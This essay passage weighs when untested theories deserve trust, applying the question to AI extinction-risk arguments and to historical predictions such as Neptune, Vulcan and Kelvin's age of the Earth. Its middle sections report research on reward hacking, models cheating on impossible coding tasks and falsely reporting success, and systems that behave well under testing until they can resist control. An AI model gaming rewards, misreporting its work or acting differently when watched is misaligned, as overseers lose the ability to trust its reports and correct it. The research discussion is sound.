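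These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under either score. Checking G's forecasts directly against outcomes could take far fewer. Suppose G gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1 per cent were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 per cent. People can therefore detect exaggerated risks when they have many rare events to count. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for human extinction because it has no such reference class, not because of the trillion figure.

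Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that forecasters do predict events that seem unique. The example comes from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, where Hickman worked. On 11 December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34 per cent four days later, 45 per cent on 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single success, chosen by an employee, and forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. The example shows that an event can look unprecedented and still be predictable, but it does not show that the same skill extends to extinction.

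Hickman's better point is that forecasts can show where differing views on extinction lead to disagreements that events can settle. For example, a person who fears AI might give an 80 per cent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, while a sceptic gives it 1 per cent. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who studies forecasting, similarly compares tracking estimates of existential risk to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s, although economists soon learn what inflation was.

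Hickman notices that Narayanan and Kapoor also make estimates. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. If the risk is too uncertain for anyone to estimate, it is hard to see how they know which policies would raise it.

### Deciding without a mature theory

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of one-sidedness by arguing that governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs, so whoever wants restrictions must justify the estimates behind them. This principle assigns the burden of proof, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small, and a government that waits for better evidence is also making a decision.

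The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further and sees no rational basis for concern about AI smarter than humans, since nobody can say what operations would produce it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that this would rule out concern about any technology that does not yet exist. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and in August 1939 he and Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons might be possible, years before anyone had built one. But physicists had already discovered nuclear fission by then, so the warning had the kind of support that Barnett and colleagues ask for. The example shows that concern about a technology can be rational before the technology exists, but it does not answer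 the demand for a tested theory.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since focused more on the consequences of powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years and eventually become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about its limits irrelevant.

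Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take the potential more seriously than the obstacles, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People who want to fit AI into existing institutions are in the opposite corner of the chart. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. They treat alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend, as one defence among several, and describe society's resilience as the most neglected.

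This position is easier to defend than the 2024 essay because it does not require settling the probability of extinction first, but resilience helps only with disasters that people survive. Kapoor and colleagues also take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. They asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Such tests can show how close AI is to improving itself, but not what goals a much more capable system would have.

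## The case for trusting theory only as far as nearby tests support it

Some researchers accept that nobody can test a superintelligence in advance, but think people should trust arguments about one only as far as tests on simpler or weaker systems support them. The economist Robin Hanson asked this of Yudkowsky in 2008, when they debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world (collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). Hanson thought abstractions, which keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest, were "way too easy" to invent, so people should check them where data are plentiful before applying them where data are scarce. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but told anyone with doubts to test the markets first on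 topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time.

Hanson preferred to reason about AI with the economics of growth, because thousands of researchers had spent decades trying its abstractions on real economies. Yudkowsky answered that past cases are not the only source of good abstractions. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, but a chemist who had never seen a poisoning could also predict it from how the poison would act on nerves and muscles. Such reasoning can apply to unprecedented events, such as the origin of life, as long as their parts are familiar. This is a good reply, but the chemist still relies on knowledge of molecules that other chemists have tested. Hanson doubted that anyone had similarly tested Yudkowsky's ideas about intelligence, and Ngo raised a similar doubt in his questions in 2021.

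Yudkowsky also asked how Hanson would have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions testable before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule can therefore miss the most important events. But an observer with untested abstractions would not necessarily have done better, since most of the stories they could invent would have been wrong.

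A harder problem for Hanson is that several abstractions can pass the same test. Moore's law describes how the number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially for decades. Yudkowsky pointed out that one can treat this growth as depending on time, on investment, or on the amount of thinking researchers do. All three fit the past, because investment and research both increased over time. Their predictions would differ if computers started doing the research, which is the case Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

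Yudkowsky found the same problem in growth economics. One model supposes that people create ideas by combining existing ones three at a time, so 100 ideas allow 161,700 combinations. The rest of the model depends only on there being more ideas than people to explore them, so a good fit to economic data supports that conclusion and not the account of where ideas come from. Hanson had also written a growth model with machine workers, and Yudkowsky complained that it left out minds that think faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a tested model before it became an untested one. Hanson defended starting with a single quantity for labour, but agreed that one could reasonably model research differently. Neither man could draw a sharp line between tested and untested abstractions, though one can still ask which parts of an argument have been tested more.

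Hanson has kept to his position. In *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they use untested abstractions. He suggests finding examples that an abstract claim applies to and checking whether related abstractions lead to the same conclusion about them.

### Steinhardt's anchors

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt is more open to untested ideas. His introduction to a series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*, contrasts two approaches to AI risk. In the engineering approach, people start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. In the philosophy approach, they start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments, such as Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories because someone asked it for paperclips. Both groups worry about AI with the wrong objectives, engineers because of cases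 like Facebook's recommender system and philosophers because of general arguments, which make them more confident than the engineers that the problem is serious.

*Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes three main "anchors", or reference classes that broadly resemble future AI. Current systems are the obvious one, but they give little warning of new abilities. Humans are useful because future systems will presumably gain skills that people have and machines still lack, but they are a single example, and it is easy to read too much human psychology into a machine. In thought experiments, researchers treat AI as an ideal optimizer and work out what it would do. This can reveal problems that neither of the other anchors would suggest, but it leaves out most of what is known about neural networks and often leaves many outcomes open. Steinhardt adds that thought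 experiments tend to get details wrong. Early ones featured a single AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

Steinhardt argues against relying only on current systems to predict future ones, because larger scale has repeatedly changed what AI can do. In one set of experiments, researchers trained networks on artificial problems in logic and mathematics. After 1,000 training steps, the networks answered every training problem correctly but almost none of the new ones. At around 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new problems suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. Anyone extrapolating from the early results would have expected the networks to keep failing. Steinhardt counts four such shifts in the history of machine learning, in about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that they are becoming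 more frequent. He admits that he probably remembered recent and striking cases more easily, so his list is better evidence that such shifts happen than that they are becoming more frequent.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as ecosystems and economies 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3. He would also accept giving thought experiments twice the weight of current systems, but considers a ratio of five to one between them indefensible in either direction. He estimated that most machine learning researchers rely 95 per cent on empirical evidence and 5 per cent on philosophy. He recommended a more even split, and put his own at 70 to 30.

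Steinhardt chose these weights by judgement, not by scoring past forecasts. When one reader asked for evidence that the philosophy approach had predicted anything better, he replied that he was claiming only that it had different strengths. Another reader found it hard to assign weights without a specific question, since future AI may resemble humans in some ways and not in others. That objection seems right, because a weight of 2 for thought experiments does not help anyone decide whether to believe a particular one.

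### Why some findings carry over

Steinhardt thinks experiments on current systems reveal a lot about later ones, and this is his biggest disagreement with the philosophy approach. He cites adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network badly misread them. Researchers discovered these in 2013. Networks have changed a great deal since then, but as of 2022 he knew of none that was immune, and the best partial remedy for all of them was training on such inputs. He also cites research from about 2016 onward showing that networks with more general training needed fewer examples to learn a new task. This trend continued, and large language models could eventually learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

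Steinhardt also offers a reason, arguing that a network that is good at a task has only a few plausible ways to handle an unfamiliar case. A network trained on American street scenes might misread a French sign, but it would probably ignore the words or treat the sign as a similar American one rather than respond at random. This affects the arguments about AI goals, because if a network could interpret its training in limitless ways, almost all of them would be bad and finding a good one would be nearly hopeless. If there are only a few natural interpretations, and "do what people want" is one of them, developers could select it with a modest amount of extra information. Steinhardt does not think they can get this information just by watching what a system does, because a system that has learned to fool people may behave the same way as one that does what they want. He hopes to get it from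 tools that examine the network's internal workings.

In biology, a group of scientists known as the phage group chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought these were too simple to teach them much about other organisms. Much of what biologists learned from viruses and bacteria turned out to hold in humans, who have some 30 trillion cells. This is partly because all life shares an ancestry, and neural networks may have no equivalent. One reader also objected that biologists already knew a lot about humans, so they knew what to look for in bacteria. Aliens who had never seen a human might study bacteria and conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers are closer to the aliens' position, so they need some reason to expect a particular finding to carry over.

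### From a thought experiment to a measurement

On this middle view, someone with a verbal argument about advanced AI should use it to predict an effect that researchers can measure in present systems, and explain why the effect should persist in more capable ones. One of Yudkowsky's warnings in the 2008 debate shows how this can work. He imagined people trying to teach an AI to value happiness by rewarding it for pictures of smiling humans, and said that a powerful AI trained this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

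Nobody can test that, but researchers can reproduce parts of the argument behind it on a small scale. They need a true reward, which stands for what people want, and a proxy reward, which measures that imperfectly and is the only thing the AI trains on. They also need a way to vary the AI's capability. If the argument is right, then as the AI becomes more capable, its proxy reward should rise while its true reward eventually falls. This prediction could fail, because a more capable AI might do better on both.

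*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes such a test. In one simulated task, an agent sets policy during a pandemic. The proxy reward counts infections and the severity of social distancing, while the true reward also includes political cost. The researchers kept the task and proxy fixed and varied model size, one of their measures of capability. In the results they plotted, larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and the true reward sometimes dropped suddenly. Longer training had a similar effect, after an initial period in which both rewards rose together. The finding that greater capability made the outcome worse is more informative than the gap between the rewards, which people could already expect from Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once someone targets it).

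*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains why this should continue. Early in training, a high proxy score is a sign of real quality, but further optimization pushes a system towards unusual outputs, for which the proxy is a poor guide. The gap between the proxy reward and the true reward therefore grows. The true reward falls only if the proxy also leaves out something the system can sacrifice for a higher score, as the pandemic proxy leaves out political cost.

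*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It considers an agent that aims to maximize a proxy reward, and measures in bits how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. Unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe, and would do better acting with no information about the true reward. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves on today's performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. So a proxy that works well in weak systems can still be disastrous in strong ones.

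The theorem assumes that the agent aims to maximize the proxy. Hubinger and his co-authors argued that training on a reward does not guarantee this, so the theorem supports the warning only for systems that pursue their proxy. The experiment also leaves out much of the original story, since a simulated policymaker cannot resist correction or take control. It supports only one step of the argument, that pursuing a flawed measure more capably can make things worse.

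*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These results show that capable models will exploit a flawed measure, but not that the problem grows with capability, because an impossible task leaves no honest way to pass.

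### When the dangerous case may be different

Some arguments cannot yet go through this process. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks humans have a weak record of judging such work, since disagreements in fields like philosophy and futurism last much longer than in the empirical sciences. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. Carlsmith places Bostrom's case for concern about AI and the 2019 paper by Hubinger and his co-authors inside it.

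Carlsmith notes that as AI has improved, researchers have become able to test ideas about deceptive systems that were once purely theoretical. They can examine a model's behaviour and internal workings and run experiments at the speed of a computer, which makes this an unusually well-equipped empirical field. He expects that building a safe superintelligence will still require conceptual work that nobody can test in time, but he is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI able to do alignment research as well as the best humans without major advances in such work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought he underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found very different numbers, which would be hard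 to make sense of without any conceptual work.

The main objection to the middle view is that a dangerous system may differ from today's in the respect that matters. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that researchers have to use substitutes for a direct test, such as honesty evaluations or experiments on weaker models, and judge how relevant the results are. Several reassuring results may also rest on the same mistaken assumption, in which case all of them could be wrong.

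Other sciences have made similar mistakes and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, much as sound travels through air. They abandoned the idea after an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that if people wrongly judge an advanced AI system to be safe, they could deploy it before anyone finds the error.

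Defenders of nearby tests can reply that this objection also needs a mechanism. Any finding might fail to carry over, and someone who rejects a reassuring test for that reason alone would have to reject the alarming ones too, including the pandemic experiment. A mature theory of how training works might settle such questions, and some researchers hope to build one modeled on physics. Until then, critics can say what would change and why. The best-known proposal is that a system with aims of its own might recognize when people are testing it and behave well until it is strong enough to stop. Researchers can already test parts of this by measuring how well models distinguish tests from real use.

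Steinhardt accepts that measurements would be unreliable for an AI that was much smarter than people and was hiding its intentions. He thinks researchers should experiment on earlier systems to learn how to avoid creating such an AI. That plan works only if the warning signs appear while the systems are still too weak to hide them.

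## What successful predictions had that failed ones lacked

Deep principles, a tested background theory and tests close to the new case all appear in well-known predictions from physics and geology, some right and some wrong. The most useful comparisons are between predictions that used similar methods but turned out differently, because the features they share cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed.

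### Ten predictions and their outcomes

Le Verrier correctly predicted Neptune's direction but misjudged its mass, distance and orbit. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) puts his estimate of its mass at about 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is 17. He also predicted an elongated orbit, but the real one is almost a circle. The errors in mass and distance partly cancelled, so the ratio that mattered most for Uranus, mass divided by the square of distance, was about one and a half times the true value. He used the same law of gravity to predict Vulcan. A planet of three Earth masses circling the Sun every three days would cause Mercury's unexplained motion, which later astronomers measured at 43 arcseconds a century, but no such planet exists.

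A later search resembles the search for Neptune even more closely. Percival Lowell used small remaining discrepancies in the orbit of Uranus to predict a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto some six degrees from one of two positions that Lowell had suggested. But Pluto has only about 0.2 per cent of the Earth's mass, roughly 1/3,200 of what Lowell predicted, so it could not have disturbed Uranus. According to Batygin and colleagues, the discrepancies were never real, and they vanished when astronomers revised Neptune's mass by 0.5 per cent after the Voyager 2 spacecraft flew past the planet.

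Einstein's theory predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's law gives if light falls as matter does. British astronomers who photographed the eclipse of May 1919 reported 1.98 arcseconds from Brazil and 1.61 from the island of Príncipe, and radio telescopes have since confirmed Einstein's figure to within 0.1 per cent. In 1887, Michelson and Morley had looked for another small optical effect. If the Earth was moving through a stationary ether, turning their apparatus should have shifted a pattern of light and dark bands by 0.4 of the distance between bands, but they found a shift of less than 0.02.

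Pauli suggested the neutrino because energy seemed to disappear in beta decay. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster had measured the heat from decaying bismuth and found only about a third of the energy expected if none had escaped. Pauli's idea gave experimenters little to measure until Enrico Fermi built a theory on it a few years later. Physicists could then calculate how rarely neutrinos react with protons, expressed as a target area of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines reported a matching result from a nuclear reactor in 1956. The close match was partly luck, because new theory soon doubled the predicted value and the experimenters then discovered that they had overestimated how many neutrinos their detector caught.

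In 1964 Peter Higgs and others proposed a field that gives elementary particles their mass, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. The theory did not fix the mass of this particle, the Higgs boson, but by early 2012 precise measurements of other particles indicated that it was probably below about 152 GeV (a proton's mass is slightly less than 1 GeV). That July, experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva announced a new particle at about 125 GeV. Given that mass, the theory predicts how often the particle appears and what it decays into, and measurements of the overall rate agree with the predicted rate to within about 10 per cent.

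Similar reasoning about symmetry had led Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow to the simplest grand unified theory in 1974. It treats three of nature's forces as one force at very high energies, and implies that protons decay after an average of at most about 10³¹ years. Physicists have watched thousands of tonnes of water for decades without seeing a proton decay, which means the lifetime for the main decay the theory predicts must exceed 10³⁴ years.

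Another failed prediction started from the Higgs boson's mass. In quantum theory, heavy particles that interact with the Higgs field tend to raise this mass enormously. Something must cancel their effects almost exactly, and many physicists thought an accidental cancellation would be unnatural. They expected the LHC to find new particles responsible for the cancellation, with masses up to about 1,000 GeV. Searches have found none, and in the most studied scenarios they rule out one candidate, the gluino, at masses up to roughly 2,000 GeV.

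The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth in 1862. He assumed that it had started out molten and had since cooled by conduction alone, like a hot block of rock. In such a body the temperature rises steeply with depth at first and more gently as time passes, so the present rise reveals the age:

t = T² / (πκG²)

Here T is the starting temperature, κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth. Kelvin took T to be 3,900 °C and G to be about 0.036 °C, which gave an age of 98 million years. He allowed a range from 20 to 400 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

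In the table, a mechanism counts as familiar if scientists had already seen the same process at work elsewhere.

| Prediction | Quantitative law | Background theory tested independently | Familiar mechanism | Precise observable | Distance from tested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | | | | | |
| Neptune | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a longitude | Small: the next planet out |
| Light bending | Yes | Partly, by Mercury's orbit | No | Yes, an angle | Moderate: light instead of planets |
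| Neutrino | Only after Fermi | Yes, conservation of energy | No | Only after Fermi | Moderate: inside the atomic nucleus |
| Higgs boson | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: decay rates but no mass | Small: energies near those already explored |
| **Wrong** | | | | | |
| Vulcan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: a spot or bright point near the Sun | Apparently small |
| Planet X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a mass and position | Small |
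| Ether drift | Yes | Partly: light waves but not the ether | Yes | Yes, a shift in the bands | Large: an effect of one part in 100 million |
| Proton decay | Yes | Partly: the forces but not their union | No | Yes, a lifetime | Very large: about 13 powers of ten in energy |
| New particles at the LHC | No, a principle with a rough threshold | Partly | No | Partly: a broad range of masses | Moderate: seven times the previous collision energy |
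| Kelvin's age of the Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nobody could yet measure it | Large: from samples of rock to a planet |

### Which features went with success

Each entry in the table is a judgement, and these cases are famous, so their proportions are not a success rate. They can still show that a feature is not enough for success. Five of the six failures had a quantitative law, so having one is not enough. Independent tests of the background theory are not enough either, since Newton's law had passed the same tests when Le Verrier predicted Vulcan as when he predicted Neptune. A familiar mechanism was more common among the failures than among the successes. Astronomers understood how planets pull on each other, and Kelvin knew how heat moves through rock, whereas Pauli and Einstein relied on processes nobody had seen.

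Distance from tested conditions separates successes from failures somewhat better, which favours the researchers who want tests close to the new case. Kelvin and the grand unified theorists extrapolated a long way and failed, while Le Verrier needed only a short step to predict Neptune. But Planet X also required only a short step, and that prediction failed. Distance is also much easier to judge afterwards. In 1859 nobody had a reason to regard Mercury's orbit as a new kind of case for Newton's law, which is wrong there by only about one part in ten million. Mercury stands out for how strong the Sun's gravity is there by a measure that comes from Einstein's theory, so nobody could have applied it then.

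Some precise predictions also failed, but the failure was obvious. Michelson and Morley could see that their result was at least 20 times too small, and within about ten years of Georgi and Glashow's proposal, detectors were ruling out the proton lifetime it implied. Naturalness was easier to adjust, because how much accidental cancellation is too much is a matter of taste. Each time the LHC failed to find the expected particles, physicists could move them to somewhat higher masses. But precision helps only if someone can make the measurement. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age went unchecked until the twentieth century, when geologists learned to date rocks by their radioactivity.

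A correct prediction also needs a law that holds under the new conditions, a complete list of the processes at work, and sound data. The prediction of Vulcan failed because Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong, and the prediction of Planet X failed because the data were wrong. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed mainly because he assumed that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that the same measurements allow an age of two or three billion years if the deep interior carries heat more quickly, for example by flowing. Rock in the mantle does flow, very slowly. Kelvin also left out heat from radioactivity, which physicists discovered only in 1896. People often blame this omission for his error, but it mattered less than his assumption about conduction.

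These conditions are close to circular, since they nearly amount to saying that a prediction succeeds when nothing is wrong with it. They are useful only if people can check them in advance, and Kelvin's case shows how hard that is. He had also estimated how long the Sun could have shone on energy from its own contraction, and concluded that it had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years. His two calculations came from different branches of physics and agreed, but both were wrong because he did not know that rock flows inside the Earth or that nuclear fusion powers the Sun. He warned that his estimate for the Sun would fail if the Sun had a source of heat unknown to science. Stating that assumption was good practice, but it gave no indication of how likely such a source was.

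The prediction of the Higgs boson had better support of this kind. Physicists had inferred its probable mass from several properties of other particles, measured at different accelerators, and the theory behind those inferences had already passed many tests at similar energies. Kelvin's two estimates agreed with each other, but geologists thought that layers of sediment must have taken far longer to build up. Anyone willing to do the sums could also have raised Perry's objection. An outsider in 1895 could have known that Kelvin's answer depended on an untested assumption about the Earth's interior, even though they had no way to know the Earth's true age.

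### Wegener and the missing mechanism

Continental drift shows that a prediction can be right even when its author has the mechanism wrong. From 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the two continents share rock formations and fossils of animals that could not have crossed an ocean. To explain the movement he suggested tidal forces and a force from the Earth's rotation that pushes continents away from the poles. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak, and most geologists rejected the theory.

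Jeffreys was right about the forces, and Wegener was right that continents move but very wrong about their speed. He relied on old longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by as much as 32 metres a year, when the real rate is about two centimetres. In 1963, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new sea floor forms at ocean ridges and spreads outwards, reversals of the Earth's magnetic field should leave matching magnetic stripes on either side. By 1966 ships had recorded stripes that were almost mirror images. This evidence from the sea floor persuaded most geologists that continents move, though they still disagreed about what drives them.

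So a prediction can be true, and scientists can accept it, without a known mechanism. Newton's law described gravity's effects without explaining their cause, yet it was enough to predict Neptune. Precise evidence of movement was likewise enough to establish continental drift. Without that evidence, geologists in 1915 had little way of knowing that Wegener's theory was better than its rivals. Many of them explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk, which also fitted the known facts. The lack of a mechanism was a poor reason to call drift impossible, but it was a reasonable ground for doubt, since a correct mechanism would also have shown that Wegener's speeds were absurd.

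### Risky predictions in physics and psychology

Popper's idea of risk explains why some successes deserve more credit than others. He considered a prediction risky if someone who did not know the theory would have expected a different result. In 1919 such a person would have expected starlight to bend by 0.87 arcseconds, following Newton, or not at all. Einstein's figure conflicted with both. Popper contrasted this with Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis, which he thought their followers could adjust to explain any event. Risk does not make a prediction more likely to come true, though. The proton-decay forecast was as risky as Einstein's, and it failed.

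Even a risky test depends on auxiliary assumptions. One of the telescopes in Brazil gave a result of about 0.93 arcseconds, which supported Newton. The astronomers discarded it because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends this decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks researchers may reject a result if their explanation of what went wrong has survived a severe test, meaning a test the explanation would probably have failed if it were false. Her critic Robert Hudson argues that there were legitimate reasons to doubt that the discarded result was unreliable.

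The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that his own field hardly ever took such risks. Meehl (1967) pointed out in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that better measurements make a theory's test harder to pass in physics and easier to pass in psychology. A physicist usually predicts a number. As instruments improve, the range of results that agree with that number narrows, and a false theory becomes less likely to survive. A psychologist usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another, and counts the theory as supported if the data rule out chance as the explanation. But almost any two groups of people differ at least slightly in almost everything. A large enough study will therefore find a difference, and it will be in the predicted direction about half the time even if the theory is worthless.

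Meehl made the argument with two imaginary urns, one of psychological theories and one of experiments. Someone draws a theory and an experiment at random, with no logical connection between them, and predicts which group will score higher. With perfect measurements, half of these predictions succeed. He compared this to a meteorologist who "predicts" rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of April. He cited data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school students as evidence that real differences are everywhere. He and David Lykken had compared 45 variables, including birth order, religion, choice of college and interest in woodworking, and 91 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant relationship.

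The argument is weaker for experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to groups, because random assignment removes most existing differences between the groups. Meehl acknowledged this but thought that nearly any treatment would still have some small effect. He also conceded that psychologists could not solve the problem by inventing numbers their theories did not support.

### Scoring how close and how bold a prediction was

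Meehl later proposed a way to give partial credit. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990) he argued that a theory earns trust by predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if it were false, a phrase he took from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A near miss on a bold prediction can be such a coincidence, so he wanted to reward both boldness and accuracy. He restated the resulting index in *Cliometric Metatheory* (Meehl, 1992):

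C = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S)

S is the range of results that seemed possible before the test, given everything else people knew. Meehl called it the *Spielraum*, German for room to move. I is the width of the interval the theory allows, and D is how far the observed value lies outside that interval, or zero if it lies inside. The first bracket is the prediction's closeness and the second is the theory's intolerance.

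For Neptune, S can be the full 360 degrees of longitude. Krajnović reports that Le Verrier's June 1846 paper predicted a longitude of 325° for the following 1 January, give or take about 10°, so I is 20°. The planet fell inside that interval, so D is zero and the index is 1 × (1 − 20/360), or about 0.94. Le Verrier's letter to Galle that September, reproduced in *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021), gave 326°32′ for the same date. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* gives the observed value as 327°24′, which is 52 arcminutes higher. If we treat the letter's figure as an exact prediction, I is zero, D is 0.87°, and the index is about 0.998.

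A prediction that gives only a direction scores much lower. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so S is 2. A theory that predicts only a positive correlation allows half of that range, and Nalborczyk's *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* notes that such a theory gets 0.5 when it is right and less when it is wrong. Suppose a bolder theory predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3, and the observed value is 0.4. That theory is strictly false, but its index is (1 − 0.1/2) × (1 − 0.2/2), or about 0.86. Meehl thought that scientists do, and should, take it more seriously than the vague theory that was right.

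The arguments about advanced AI mostly make directional predictions. The 2022 pandemic simulation, for example, tested whether more capable agents would earn less true reward, but not how much less. By Meehl's standard, one success of this kind is weak support. It may deserve somewhat more credit than correctly guessing a coin toss if people had good reason to expect the opposite, but the index can account for that background knowledge only through the choice of S.

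That choice can change the result greatly. Kelvin allowed ages for the Earth from 20 to 400 million years, and even the upper figure was about 4.1 billion years too low. If S runs from zero to 5 billion years, his index is about 0.16. If it runs to 10 billion, the index is 0.56, and one of the best-known failures in science scores higher than a correct directional prediction. In 1862 there was no agreed upper limit. The index can also reward a coincidence. Pluto lay about six degrees from one of Lowell's two predicted positions, so his theory would score roughly 0.98 on longitude alone, although the planet he described did not exist. Meehl's remedy was to average the index over many tests and to ask how varied those tests were. An average that included Pluto's mass and brightness would have revealed the coincidence.

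Meehl also thought that when a prediction fails, scientists should keep the core of the theory and blame an auxiliary assumption only if the theory already has a strong record, which he called "money in the bank." By this rule, Le Verrier was entitled to defend Newton's law when Mercury's orbit did not fit it, since few theories have had so strong a record. That record made it reasonable to look first for an unseen planet, but it did not guarantee that one existed.

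### Whether it matters that the prediction came first

Meehl deliberately left out of his index whether a theorist knew the result beforehand, though many scientists and philosophers think this matters a great deal. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among those who held that evidence supports a theory more strongly if it was discovered after the theory.

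Maher used his coin-toss example to prove that this can be true. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if someone had put the odds at a trillion to one against anybody having a reliable way to predict coin tosses, 99 correct calls would shift the odds overwhelmingly in favour of a reliable method. The philosopher Marc Lange then changed the example so that the coin strictly alternates between tails and heads. Now someone who has watched the first 99 tosses seems about as trustworthy on toss 100 as someone who predicted all 99, because everyone can see the pattern. Lange concluded that prediction matters because it suggests that a theory's parts belong together, and that we learn little from prediction when we can already see that they do.

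John Worrall goes further and denies that timing matters at all. He asks whether scientists needed a result to fill in a blank in the theory. For instance, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from sodium. Physicists can calculate that wavelength from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits, but then the pattern does not support the claim that light is a wave, because the calculation assumes it. If the same wavelength correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that does support the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account, properly understood, is a less well formulated version of his own.

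Mercury illustrates Worrall's point. According to Batygin and colleagues, the motion that an inner planet would cause depends on its mass times the square of its distance from the Sun. Le Verrier could therefore have matched almost any motion by choosing a suitable mass and distance for his proposed planet, Vulcan. Einstein's theory has no such adjustable number. Measurements of the Sun and Mercury's orbit fixed its prediction, which would have been wrong if it were anything other than 43 arcseconds. Mercury's already known motion was therefore a severe test of relativity but gave little support to Vulcan.

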